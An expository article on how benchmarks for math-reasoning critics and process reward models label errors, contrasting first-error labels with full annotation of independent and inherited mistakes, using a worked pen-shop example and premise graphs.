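# Multiple and inherited errors that first-error labels leave out

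## What a first-error label records and why annotators stop there

A large language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. To check that reasoning, researchers divide it into steps. A step is a unit of the solution, usually a paragraph or a line, that a reader can judge on its own. A critic, which many papers call a "verifier", is a model that reads the solution and reports where it is wrong. Developers use critics to pick the best of several solutions and to supply rewards when training a model to reason. Critics also matter for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check unaided.

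Some critics are general language models prompted to check a solution paragraph by paragraph. Others are process reward models (PRMs), which developers train to score each step's correctness, typically as a probability. An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns only from whether each solution's final answer is right.

A critic's precision is the share of its reported errors that are real, and its recall is the share of all real errors that it reports. A critic that flags nearly every step will have high recall and poor precision, while one that flags only the most blatant mistakes will tend to have high precision and poor recall. Checking the critic's reports one at a time is enough to measure precision, but measuring recall requires a complete list of the errors in the solution, including those the critic missed. Many datasets for testing critics have no such list. They instead contain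 a first-error label, which gives the index of the earliest wrong step or marks that no step is wrong.

### A solution with several mistakes

For example, a shop buys 12 boxes of 15 pens for $180 in total and pays $25 in rent. It discards 30 pens and sells the rest at $2 each. What is its profit as a percentage of its costs? The shop sells 150 pens for $300 and its costs are $205, so its profit is $95, or about 46% of its costs. The solution below gives 35%.

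| Step | Text of the solution | What a full check finds | First-error label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 15 = 170 pens | The product is 180 | Wrong |
| 2 | 170 − 30 = 140 pens | Sound subtraction, but 150 pens remain | – |
| 3 | 140 × 2 = $280 revenue | Sound multiplication, but the revenue is $300 | – |
| 4 | The costs are $180 and $25 | Correct | – |
| 5 | 180 + 25 = $215 | The sum is $205 | – |
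| 6 | 280 − 215 = $65 profit | Sound subtraction, but the profit is $95 | – |
| 7 | 65 / 215 = 35% | The quotient is about 30% | – |

The first-error label for this solution records only step 1. A full check finds native errors, meaning mistakes made in the step itself, at steps 1, 5 and 7. Step 5 has an independent later error. It adds two correct figures but gets the wrong sum, so correcting step 1 would not fix it. Steps 2, 3 and 6 have inherited errors, which follow validly from an earlier wrong number. Step 7 starts from wrong numbers and also divides them incorrectly.

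None of this can be recovered from the label. A different solver might have made one mistake, at step 1, then calculated correctly from 170 pens to a profit of about 37%, and that solution would have the same label. Suppose a critic reports errors at steps 1 and 4. If only the three native errors count, its precision is one half and its recall is one third. Someone with only the first-error label could confirm the report on step 1, but could not score the false alarm at step 4 or the misses at steps 5 and 7.

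### From 1,560 solutions to PRM800K

The practice goes back at least to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company DeepMind compared two ways of training models to reason. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final answer alone, and process supervision gives feedback on the steps. The researchers used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A step qualified if the information in it was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution any more without undoing that step. The researchers used this single mark to label every step before the mistake "correct", and the mistaken step and everything after it "incorrect". This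 produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

Annotators could identify the first wrong step consistently, at least on easy problems. Uesato and colleagues measured 92% agreement, which they consider slightly too high because they had screened out unreliable annotators on the same set of problems. At first they also asked annotators to correct that step, but they found it difficult to explain precisely enough what a correction should look like.

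A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did similar work at OpenAI on a far larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to it.

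Labellers worked in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the labels, they rated several possible next steps at each point, and the solution continued from one of the good ones. If all the candidates were bad, the labeller could write a step. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeller stopped at the first negative step. Labellers did not judge how a model continues after its own mistake in either phase. The stopping rule also helps explain why 74% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 13% of the second-phase solutions end correctly.

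The first reason Lightman and colleagues give for stopping at the first mistake is that it makes the comparison between outcome and process supervision fairer. For a correct solution, both indicate that every step is correct. For a flawed one, both indicate that there is at least one mistake, and process supervision also shows where the first one is. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision even more of an information advantage, and a better result for it would have been harder to interpret.

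Their second reason is that, without an answer key, finding the first mistake takes no more work than judging the whole solution. A solution is correct only if all its steps are, so a reader has to check it from the top. The reader can call it correct after reaching the end without finding a mistake, or flawed as soon as one appears, since no later step can change that verdict. Judging the solution and finding its first mistake are therefore the same task.

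The equivalence holds for a reader who goes in order and has no other evidence. Someone who notices that 180 + 25 is not 215 knows that the pen-shop solution is flawed without having found its first mistake. Someone with an answer key can tell from the 35% alone. Lightman and colleagues grant that most MATH problems have answers that are easy to check, but they expect this to change in more complex domains. More importantly, the argument equates finding the first mistake with judging the whole solution, and it leaves out the separate task of listing every mistake. A reader can tell that the pen-shop solution is wrong after one line but has to read seven to list its mistakes.

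Both reasons come from the design of one experiment. They explain why a team that had a limited budget and needed to preserve a comparison would stop at step 1, but they do not imply that the later steps are unimportant or impossible to label.

### ProcessBench and the steps after a wrong premise

PRM800K was mainly training data. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the Qwen team at Alibaba, made the first-error label a standard way to test critics. The critic receives a problem and a solution with steps numbered from 0, and returns the index of the earliest step with an error, or −1 if all the steps are correct. An error may be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification, and annotators did not have to record which. The benchmark's score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

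One of its cases is the problem of finding the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution has five paragraphs. The first two correctly reduce 568° to 208°. The third uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), to get −28°. The fourth correctly states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°. The fifth concludes that n = 28, but the correct answer is 152. The label is 2, for the third paragraph. The correct fourth paragraph and the incorrect fifth have no labels.

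Zheng and colleagues justify stopping at the first error by arguing that, after it, it is no longer clear what it would mean for a step to be correct. They cite Lightman and colleagues in support, but the passage on PRM800K's design does not mention this reason. Suppose that one step finds x = 2 where the right value is x = 3. The steps that follow may obey every rule of algebra and still use the wrong x. Whether a reader accepts such a step depends on whether they check that it follows from the line above or that its result is true. In step 2 of the pen-shop solution, for example, 170 − 30 is 140, but the shop does not have 140 pens.

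The usual explanation for stopping at the first error has become that the correctness of later steps is ambiguous. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) gives this reason for labelling nothing past the first error, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes the correctness of the individual later steps as "ill-defined". In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) define the training data for a supervised PRM as solutions paired with the position of the first wrong step, and give the ambiguity as their reason in a footnote.

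There is some evidence that steps after a first error are hard to label. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect wrong steps from traces of a model's internal computation, and used a stronger language model to label the steps. To check those labels, four of the authors annotated about 700 steps from Boolean and arithmetic exercises, with at least two people on each step. The annotators agreed 87.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42, though the authors warn that kappa can come out too low when wrong steps are as rare as they were here. The vast majority of the disagreements concerned steps after an initial error.

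The finding establishes that careful people disagree about such steps, but it leaves open whether a rule could settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues told the labelling model to check whether the operations were correct and the reasoning sound, but gave it no guidance on a step that works properly from a wrong value. If the human annotators used similar criteria, disagreement would be expected, and an explicit rule might have prevented much of it.

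The ambiguity applies only to steps that use a wrong result, but the stopping rule also leaves out steps that don't. Step 5 of the pen-shop solution uses two correct values, $180 and $25, and its sum is wrong on any reading.

### How the experts annotated ProcessBench

Even the single index took a lot of work to obtain. ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions and divided them into paragraphs in very different ways, so Zheng and colleagues had another model redraw the paragraph breaks to make each step a complete piece of reasoning. They then sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

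The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators first examined each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth joined until three had given the same index. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. About 30% of the solutions dropped out during annotation, nearly all for this reason.

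Among the cases that survived, the first three experts agreed at once far more often on correct solutions than on flawed ones:

| Source of the problems | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Since the table omits the discarded solutions, it overstates how readily the experts agreed. Part of the gap probably arises because two experts who both consider a solution flawed can still name different steps, while two who consider it correct have only one answer to give. Subtle errors may account for another part. Uesato and colleagues found that mistakes are harder to locate when the final answer is right. In Omni-MATH, 51.8% of the solutions with a right final answer contain a wrong step, and these make up about a third of the flawed solutions there. But only 7 of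 the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions have a right final answer, and the gap is just as wide there.

Whatever its causes, the disagreement matters for any plan to label more than the first error. If doctoral-level annotators often need a fourth or fifth opinion to locate one error, listing every error will take more annotation and probably produce noisier labels. But stopping at the first error leaves much of the text unjudged. The flawed OlympiadBench solutions average 8.9 steps, and a large share of the first errors in that subset fall between the second and sixth steps.

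Even so, researchers still use ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) tests its critic on the benchmark by taking the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted location of the error. Scores for later steps don't affect the prediction.

### Three treatments of the remaining steps

Papers that "stop at the first error" do different things with the rest of the solution.

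In ProcessBench, labelling stops at the first error, but the critic still receives the complete solution, including the unlabelled steps that follow. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* uses the same convention for training labels. With 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, a solution's labels are either all 1s or a row of 1s that ends in a single 0. In the pen shop example, this leaves one 0 and six unjudged steps, which an annotator could judge later.

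In other datasets, the solution text itself stops at the first error. Zhao and colleagues follow what they call a "strict truncation policy", keeping the steps up to and including the first wrong one and deleting the rest. In their example, a solution drops a pair of parentheses from a Boolean expression, then evaluates the altered expression correctly and reaches a wrong result. The dataset omits those later evaluations. According to Zheng and colleagues, all solutions in the test set from PRM800K's second phase also end at the earliest wrong step, so they counted only 90 complete solutions, all from the first phase, when they compared PRM800K with their own benchmark. (The released PRM800K files store the model's full text in a separate field, so the missing steps are recoverable there.) After truncation, the pen-shop solution consists of the line "12 × 15 = 170 pens", so a critic that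 reads it cannot find the mistakes in steps 5 and 7 or wrongly flag step 4.

The third treatment, from Uesato and colleagues, marks every step after the first error wrong by default. This is accurate under their definition, because the label covers all the steps so far, not just the current one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* states the same idea formally. Let y(t) = 1 if the first t steps contain an error and y(t) = 0 if they do not. Then y(t + 1) ≥ y(t), since adding steps cannot remove an earlier error. If y(t) is read as a judgment of step t alone, however, step 4 of the pen-shop solution counts as an error even though it correctly restates the two costs.

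The default marks add no information either. If the first error is at step j, then y(t) is 1 exactly when t ≥ j, so the whole row of labels follows from j. The pen-shop solution has three native errors, but counting the steps labeled wrong would give one under the first treatment, one under the second and seven under the third.

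## Later mistakes that do not depend on the first one

An independent later error, such as the wrong sum in step 5 of the pen-shop solution, is a native error that comes after the first mistake and does not follow from it. Two tests can identify such an error. The repair test checks whether the later mistake would remain if someone corrected the first one. The local test checks whether the step follows from its inputs, whether or not they are true.

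| Step | Does it follow from what it uses? | What happens after correcting step 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2: 170 − 30 = 140 | Yes | It becomes 180 − 30 = 150, which is right |
| 5: 180 + 25 = 215 | No, the sum is 205 | Nothing changes, and the sum is still wrong |
| 7: 65 / 215 = 35% | No, the quotient is about 30% | It becomes 85 / 215, which the solver never worked out |

Step 5 is an error under both tests, because the addition is wrong in itself and stays wrong after the repair. Only the local test gives a clear answer on step 7. With 180 pens in step 1 and the wrong total still in step 5, the profit is $85, so the last line has to divide 85 by 215. Nobody can tell from the text whether the solver would have got that division right.

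The tests can also disagree outright. Suppose a sign slip gives a length of −4, and the solver, knowing lengths are positive, writes 4 on the next line without explanation. The local test counts dropping the sign as a native error because the step is unjustified. The repair test does not, because correcting the slip removes the reason for dropping the sign. A complete list of mistakes should include both, so the local test is better for deciding what to list. The repair test is more useful for estimating how much a single correction would fix.

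### What a repair changes

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a formal version of the repair test for multi-agent systems, in which several language models take turns working on a task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, they call a mistake decisive if correcting it turns a failed run into a successful one. They label the earliest decisive mistake, but note that a run may contain several mistakes and that some do no harm.

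The result depends on what happens to the rest of the run after the correction. Zhang and colleagues change the later actions to be correct. Correcting step 1 of the pen-shop solution this way would make steps 5 and 7 correct by stipulation, which would hide the independent error.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead corrects one action and then lets the agents continue from there. If the solver repeats its bad addition, correcting step 1 gives an answer of about 40% at best, when the right answer is about 46%. Correcting only step 5 gives about 37%, and correcting only step 7 gives about 30%. No single correction produces the right answer, so the solution has no decisive step and, under the paper's definition, gets no label. Two independent errors that each make the answer wrong can therefore leave a failed run unlabeled. *ReCast* (2026), which also re-runs the system after a correction,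 warns that a label on one step does not imply that the other steps are free of errors.

The local test avoids these complications because it needs no second run. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module, assuming that the earlier results used in it are correct. In one proof for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a proposition establishes that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition, but its elements have different signs. The checker flagged the lemma, which it could do without determining whether the proposition was true.

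### Where independent errors arise

Independent errors can occur wherever a solution branches. A proof by cases is the simplest example, since a mistake in the case of even n usually doesn't affect the case of odd n. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, wrote instructions for a critic that cover such errors. After a critical error, such as a false calculation or an invalid inference, the critic must skip the steps that rely on it but still find and check any fully independent parts of the solution, such as other cases. After a gap in justification, it must assume the step's conclusion is true and check everything that follows. The model that wrote the solution then uses the critic's report to revise it. If the report stopped at the first error, each further mistake would need another round.

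Proofs that combine several lemmas can also contain errors that are independent of each other. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked 30 mathematicians to referee 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten unpublished research problems. One submission to a problem in discrete probability relied on two key lemmas, which it presented as consequences of published work. The referees found a counterexample to one lemma and no valid derivation of the other, and the cited sources seemed to contain neither. Another system's submission reduced the main cases to a similar pair of lemmas, again with no support for either, so proving one would still have left the other unsupported.

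Questions with several parts can also lead to separate mistakes. A geometry problem in the same batch required both a lower bound and an explicit construction. One submission got the lower bound wrong by using a theorem that did not apply. It also gave only a vague heuristic for the construction, a gap that correcting the bound would not have filled.

Even a single calculation can have separate branches. The pen-shop solution works out revenue in steps 1 to 3 and costs in steps 4 and 5, and doesn't combine them until step 6. A mistake in the revenue steps therefore can't account for a mistake in the cost steps.

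### Fatal and recoverable errors in AdvancedMathBench

A first-error label marks the earliest mistake, which may be the least important. This is the main objection to such labels in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of university-level mathematics benchmarks from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The suite includes VerifierBench, which tests critics on 888 proofs written by language models. Kong and colleagues reject first-error-only labelling, citing PRM800K and ProcessBench among the examples. They argue that models often make minor slips before a more serious failure, so an annotator who stops at the first mistake may record something trivial and miss the flaw that invalidates the proof.

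The First Proof referees noticed that the AI solutions tended to treat routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps. The most serious gap is therefore likely to be in one of those hard steps, which may not come near the beginning.

VerifierBench's annotators, who have doctoral-level training in mathematics, must review the whole proof and sort its mistakes by severity. A fatal error invalidates the overall argument or prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion. Examples include proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient. A recoverable error is a local problem, such as a notation slip or a minor algebraic mistake, that a small correction or extra justification would fix without changing the strategy. If annotators are unsure which category applies, they flag the case for discussion.

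| Field | What the annotator enters |
|---|---|
| Reviewer comment | An assessment of the whole proof: which parts are correct, which fail, and why |
| First fatal error step | The index of the first fatal error, or −1 if there is none |
| Recoverable error steps | The indices of the recoverable errors before the first fatal one, or −1 if there are none |
| Remark | Notes on abnormal cases, such as missing text or a flawed problem statement |
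| Report error case | A flag for items that nobody can properly judge |

The annotators also see several models' assessments of the proof, including predictions of the first wrong step. They are told not to trust these by default, but the predictions may still draw their attention to mistakes that models already find easily.

An example in the appendix shows how the fields work. The task is to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. The proof looks for stationary curves, whose length does not change to first order under small deformations that preserve the area. In step 5 it concludes that such a curve has constant curvature. It defines a normal vector that points to the right of the direction of travel but then applies a formula for one that points to the left, which gives the curvature the wrong sign. The curvature is still constant,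 which is all the proof needs.

The last step, step 9, is the claim that the circle is the shortest curve. A shortest curve would have to be stationary, and the only stationary curves are circles, so if a shortest curve exists, it must be a circle. But the proof never shows that one exists. The experts recorded step 5 as recoverable and step 9 as fatal.

Step 9 is an independent later error by both tests. Correcting the sign in step 5 does not fill the gap in step 9, and the conclusion of step 9 would not follow even if every earlier step were right. If the first-error label counts the sign slip, the label is 5. A critic that reports the slip as the first error then receives full credit, while a critic that misses it but finds the missing existence proof receives none.

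VerifierBench's scoring reverses that order. A model compares each critic's report with the experts' annotations and gives it 1 for finding both errors without material false alarms. A report gets 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses the recoverable sign slip, and 0.5 if it rejects the proof because of the sign slip alone.

### Errors after the first fatal one

Kong and colleagues call their method full-chain annotation, but its step labels end at the first fatal error. Annotators are asked to record all relevant issues up to that point but need not record later ones, because the argument has already failed. A reviewer may mention a later flaw in a comment, but the data has no field for it. The scoring also ignores later errors when it judges whether a critic's report is complete, so reporting a second fatal error does not improve a critic's score.

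For the proof with two unsupported lemmas, this protocol would record the first lemma as fatal and omit the second. For the pen-shop solution, the label depends on a debatable judgment about the severity of step 1. Annotators might consider 12 × 15 = 170 fatal because it prevents the solution from reaching the right answer. The label would then list only step 1, omitting steps 5 and 7 as a first-error label does. But the slip is also a minor arithmetic mistake that anyone could correct without changing the method, which fits the definition of a recoverable error. If the annotators treated all three native errors that way, the label would list steps 1, 5 and 7.

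The protocol is also closer to the group's earlier practice than the criticism of first-error labels suggests. In December 2025, several of the same researchers labelled only the first error in each solution. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) justified this in *OPV* by arguing that later steps rest on faulty premises and so lack mathematical soundness, even if they are valid in isolation. This argument gives a reason to distrust inherited errors but does not cover independent ones.

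Wu and colleagues told annotators to pass over "flawed but tolerable" steps, meaning imperfect steps that come before the first definite error and can be corrected in two or three sentences. Their label therefore already marked something close to the first fatal error. VerifierBench also records the tolerable slips before that error. Neither dataset labels the steps after it, which make up a good deal of the text. In the OPV test set, solutions have about seven steps on average, and the average position of the labelled error is between 2.5 and 3.3, depending on the level of the problems.

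### When one index is enough for a verdict

A first-error label is sufficient for accepting or rejecting a proof if, as Lightman and colleagues assume, every step must be right.

Mathematicians often apply a looser standard. The First Proof organisers passed solutions that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning a few errors that were easy to correct, but not solutions that needed major revisions. Under a standard like this, the label 5 on the proof about circles is misleading. A referee would reject that proof but pass one that made the same sign slip and went on to show that a shortest curve exists, even though both would carry the same label.

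In a similar case from the First Proof reports, one referee noticed that the middle of a solution contained a description of its strategy that was "at best misleading" and possibly false. The description had no technical role in the proof, and the referee rated the solution essentially flawless. An annotator looking for the earliest incorrect statement could reasonably have marked that passage, making a sound proof appear to have failed there.

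One remedy is to set a severity threshold before choosing the index. Uesato and colleagues asked for the first major mistake, and Wu and colleagues exempted tolerable steps. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) uses the same idea in a prompt for critics. The critic must accept a section of a proof if its only problems are small and easy to fix. If the section is incorrect, the critic must describe its most harmful error, wherever it occurs. With a suitable threshold, a single index can support a verdict even under the looser standard, but it does not show how many serious errors there are.

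Applying a threshold takes judgment, and experts find it difficult. Some First Proof referees asked the editors where the boundaries between grades were. Zhang and colleagues found that several agents often made mistakes in the same run, and that deciding which mistake was most severe was sometimes subjective. Their three annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

VerifierBench distinguishes fatal errors from recoverable ones but counts a proof as correct only if it has neither, even though under its guidelines recoverable errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof. A critic that accepts a proof whose only flaw is a recorded notation slip scores zero, the same as one that accepts a proof with a fatal error. The dataset stores the two kinds of error in separate fields, so anyone who wants to tolerate recoverable errors can base the verdict on the fatal-error field alone.

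### How many separate errors flawed solutions contain

Few researchers have counted the separate errors in flawed solutions. The most direct figures come from Barkallah and colleagues, who turned the First Proof referee reports into a benchmark. They used a language model to merge duplicate complaints from different referees, which left 24 errors in 13 flawed proofs, or about 1.8 per proof. Labeling only the first error in each proof would record at most 13 of the 24.

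The true average for the First Proof solutions is probably higher. On the organisers' advice, Barkallah and colleagues excluded every solution from one of the four AI systems because each of its proofs contained so many errors. They also dropped the solutions on which the referees' ratings differed. The referees' main task was to grade the solutions, so a referee who had found a decisive flaw had little reason to look for more.

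The same researchers collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, and found 109 error locations in the revision notes. That is barely more than one per paper, but it includes only the errors that the authors noticed and chose to mention. One note lists corrections to both a theorem and a lemma.

Other sources do not count independent later mistakes separately. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains 200 solutions to competition problems in which annotators judged every step, and 780 of the 1,860 steps are wrong. That is nearly four per solution, but the total includes steps that are wrong only because they build on an earlier mistake. *IMProofBench* (2025) reports the percentage of responses that contain each type of error. For example, 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses contain a logical error, but a response with three logical errors counts the same as a response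 with one. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) acknowledges that a single proof may contain several errors, and gives the total for each error type and the average position of the first error.

None of these figures counts only the later errors that are independent of the first. Even for the 24 errors from the First Proof reports, which are distinct complaints, nobody has checked how many would remain after correcting the first one in each proof.

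## Errors inherited from an earlier wrong step

Steps 2, 3 and 6 of the pen-shop solution have inherited errors. A valid inference guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. Step 2 starts from 170 pens instead of 180, so it gives no reason to believe that the shop has 140 left. Step 3 multiplies 140 by $2 and gets $280, which is wrong for the same reason, even though 170 doesn't appear in that step.

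Step 6 inherits two separate errors, because it subtracts costs of $215 from revenue of $280 and both figures are wrong. Correcting only step 1 would raise the profit from $65 to $85, and correcting only step 5 would raise it to $75. Correcting both would give the true profit of $95.

### True conclusions from false premises

A step with an inherited error is unsupported, but it can still be true. Suppose the question had also asked whether the shop made any profit. The solver could validly conclude from the $65 in step 6 that it did, and this would be true even though the $65 is wrong.

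In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave errors inherited from an earlier wrong step their own category. They used 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure and developed their list of error types by reading 120 solutions from four language models. In their list, a premise can misinterpret the law or the question, be irrelevant, or contain invented facts. They classified conclusions by whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the premises were false or incomplete.

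In one question, Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year program and has no clear plans for afterwards. Many models answer that her legal home is still Montana because the program is short. The right answer is Denver, since her open-ended plans count as an intent to stay indefinitely. A model that invented a permanent job there for her would also answer Denver, and Mishra and colleagues would class that answer as a right conclusion from false premises.

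Their category is broader than inherited errors because it counts an irrelevant premise as a false one, so it can include a right answer that doesn't depend on the flawed premise. Similarly, when a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, a first-error label gives the position of that step but not whether the answer depends on it. Determining this requires a record of which earlier steps each step uses.

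### Premise graphs

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, proposed such a record. A Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain (PARC) is a solution in which every step comes with a list of its premises, meaning the earlier steps that it uses. A set of premises has to meet two conditions:

- **Verifiability:** the premises are enough to check whether the step is correct.
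- **Minimality:** without any one of them, the check is no longer possible.

Let F(s | P) = 1 if someone can check step s using only the steps in P, and 0 otherwise. Then P is a premise set for s if F(s | P) = 1 and F(s | P \ {p}) = 0 for every p in P. A wrong step also has premises. For example, step 4 of the pen-shop solution is the premise of step 5, because a reader needs the two costs in step 4 to see that the sum in step 5 is wrong.

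Drawing an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it gives a directed acyclic graph, a network whose arrows never lead back to where they started. This is the graph for the pen-shop solution:

```
1 ──> 2 ──> 3 ──> 6 ──> 7
                  ^     ^
      4 ──> 5 ────┴─────┘
```

PARC also treats the problem statement as a premise and calls it step 0. The drawing omits step 0, but steps 1 to 4 all use numbers from it.

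The definition does not always determine which premises a step has. If step 4 had misquoted the rent as $35, and step 5 had added 180 and 35 to get 215, a checker could compare step 5 with either step 4 or the problem statement. The error in step 5 would be inherited if the premise were step 4, but native if it were the problem statement, because nothing there supports the 35.

Mukherjee and colleagues had language models find the premises of each step. Asking once per step for all its premises worked better than asking about every pair of steps, which took more computation and often led models to mark indirect dependencies. In the pen-shop graph, that would mean an arrow from step 1 straight to step 3. With one question per step, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in GSM8K solutions with 86% precision, and Llama 3.1 70B found 98% with 81% precision. On the harder MATH problems, precision fell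 to about 70% for both models.

The researchers consider recall more important here because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check, while an extra one does no harm. That is reasonable for checking a single step, but an extra arrow does cause harm when the graph is used to trace how errors spread. If a model drew an arrow from step 1 to step 4, the correct list of costs in step 4 would appear to inherit the wrong number of pens from step 1.

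Researchers were judging steps against their premises alone before PARC. In *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022) built a system that derives a conclusion from everyday scientific facts as a tree, in which each statement should follow from the ones directly beneath it. Three annotators judged whether each of 300 steps followed from its premises, and their agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 0.42 that Zhao and colleagues measured, but the higher figure suggests that people can judge a step fairly consistently when they know which premises to judge it against.

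### Running PARC on the pen-shop solution

The PARC algorithm has three stages. In the first, a model finds the premises of each step. In the second, the model checks each step for native errors. It first checks the calculation using the step alone, then checks whether the step follows from the problem and the step's premises. The prompt for the second check tells the model to assume that the premises are correct.

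The third stage searches the graph and needs no further judgment from the model. If a step passed the second stage but at least one of its premises is incorrect, the algorithm marks it as an "accumulation error", the paper's name for an inherited error.

The published pseudocode for this last stage does not define "incorrect". The word could cover only the native errors from the second stage, in which case an error is passed along just one arrow of the graph. It could also cover the inherited errors that the third stage has already marked, in which case an error is passed all the way down the graph.

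| Step | Premises | Native error? | Label if errors travel one arrow | Label if errors travel all the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem | Yes | Native | Native |
| 2 | Problem, step 1 | No | Inherited | Inherited |
| 3 | Problem, step 2 | No | **Correct** | **Inherited** |
| 4 | Problem | No | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Step 4 | Yes | Native | Native |
| 6 | Steps 3 and 5 | No | Inherited | Inherited |
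| 7 | Steps 5 and 6 | Yes | Native | Native |

Only step 3's label changes. The only earlier step it relies on is step 2, which has no native error, so the revenue of $280 counts as correct under the one-arrow reading. Step 6 gets the right label under either reading, but only because it also uses step 5.

The difference is larger if step 1 is the solver's only mistake. On the one-arrow reading, the algorithm then flags steps 1 and 2 and accepts every later step, including the wrong final answer.

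Mukherjee and colleagues almost certainly meant errors to pass down the whole chain of dependent steps. Under their written definition, a step is correct only if its premises are also correct, so step 2 is incorrect and therefore so is step 3. The pseudocode goes through the steps in order, so step 2 already has its new label when the pseudocode reaches step 3. They also describe the third stage as a depth-first search, which follows a path to its end before trying another and would be pointless for checking only a step's direct premises. Their worked example does not settle the matter, since its inherited error comes directly after the native one.

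Anyone who reimplements the method should make this explicit, because most solutions in the paper's data are close to a single line of dependent steps. The average solution has 7.3 steps, and the longest path through its graph is about 6. In a line that long, the one-arrow version would catch the step right after a mistake but miss the later steps that inherit it. These averages cover 1,370 graphs, although the dataset contains only 607 solutions, and the paper does not explain the difference.

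The algorithm gives each step only one label, and a native error takes priority, so the label on step 7 records the bad division but not the wrong numbers that went into it. The model also sees the problem statement when it decides whether a step follows. For step 2, it sees both "12 boxes of 15 pens" and the false total of 170, and is told to assume both are right. If it notices the conflict, it may call step 2 a native error.

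### Accuracy by error type on PERL

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. Llama 3.1 8B generated solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections, and the researchers kept 203 with right answers and 214 with wrong ones. They had GPT-4o create another 190, each by inserting a mistake into a correct solution and adjusting the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview then labelled each step's premises and errors.

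It marked 2,134 steps as correct, 764 as native errors and 741 as accumulation (inherited) errors. Inherited errors make up almost half of the 1,505 wrong steps. First-error labels on the 404 flawed solutions would mark at most 404 of those steps, or about 27%.

The split between native and inherited errors is less certain than their total. o1-preview was instructed to classify a step that "uses a wrong value of a variable" as a logical inconsistency (a native error) and a step that uses "wrong intermediate results" as an accumulation error (an inherited one). Step 2 of the pen-shop solution fits both descriptions. Two authors checked 71 samples, about a tenth of the data, and disagreed with the error labels in five and the premises in four.

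The researchers then compared two methods of classifying each step. In the full-context method, a model received the problem and the solution so far, and labeled the step as correct, one of two kinds of native error, or an accumulation error. In the premise method, it went through the three stages of PARC. The researchers also ran the premise method with o1-preview's premises in place of the model's own. The table gives the share of steps that each model classified correctly in the naturally flawed GSM8K solutions, after merging the two kinds of native error. Models did worse on these solutions than on the ones with planted errors.

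| Model and input | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full context | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, its own premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o, o1-preview's premises | 96.8% | 60.0% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, its own premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, o1-preview's premises | 90.2% | 75.3% | 55.6% |

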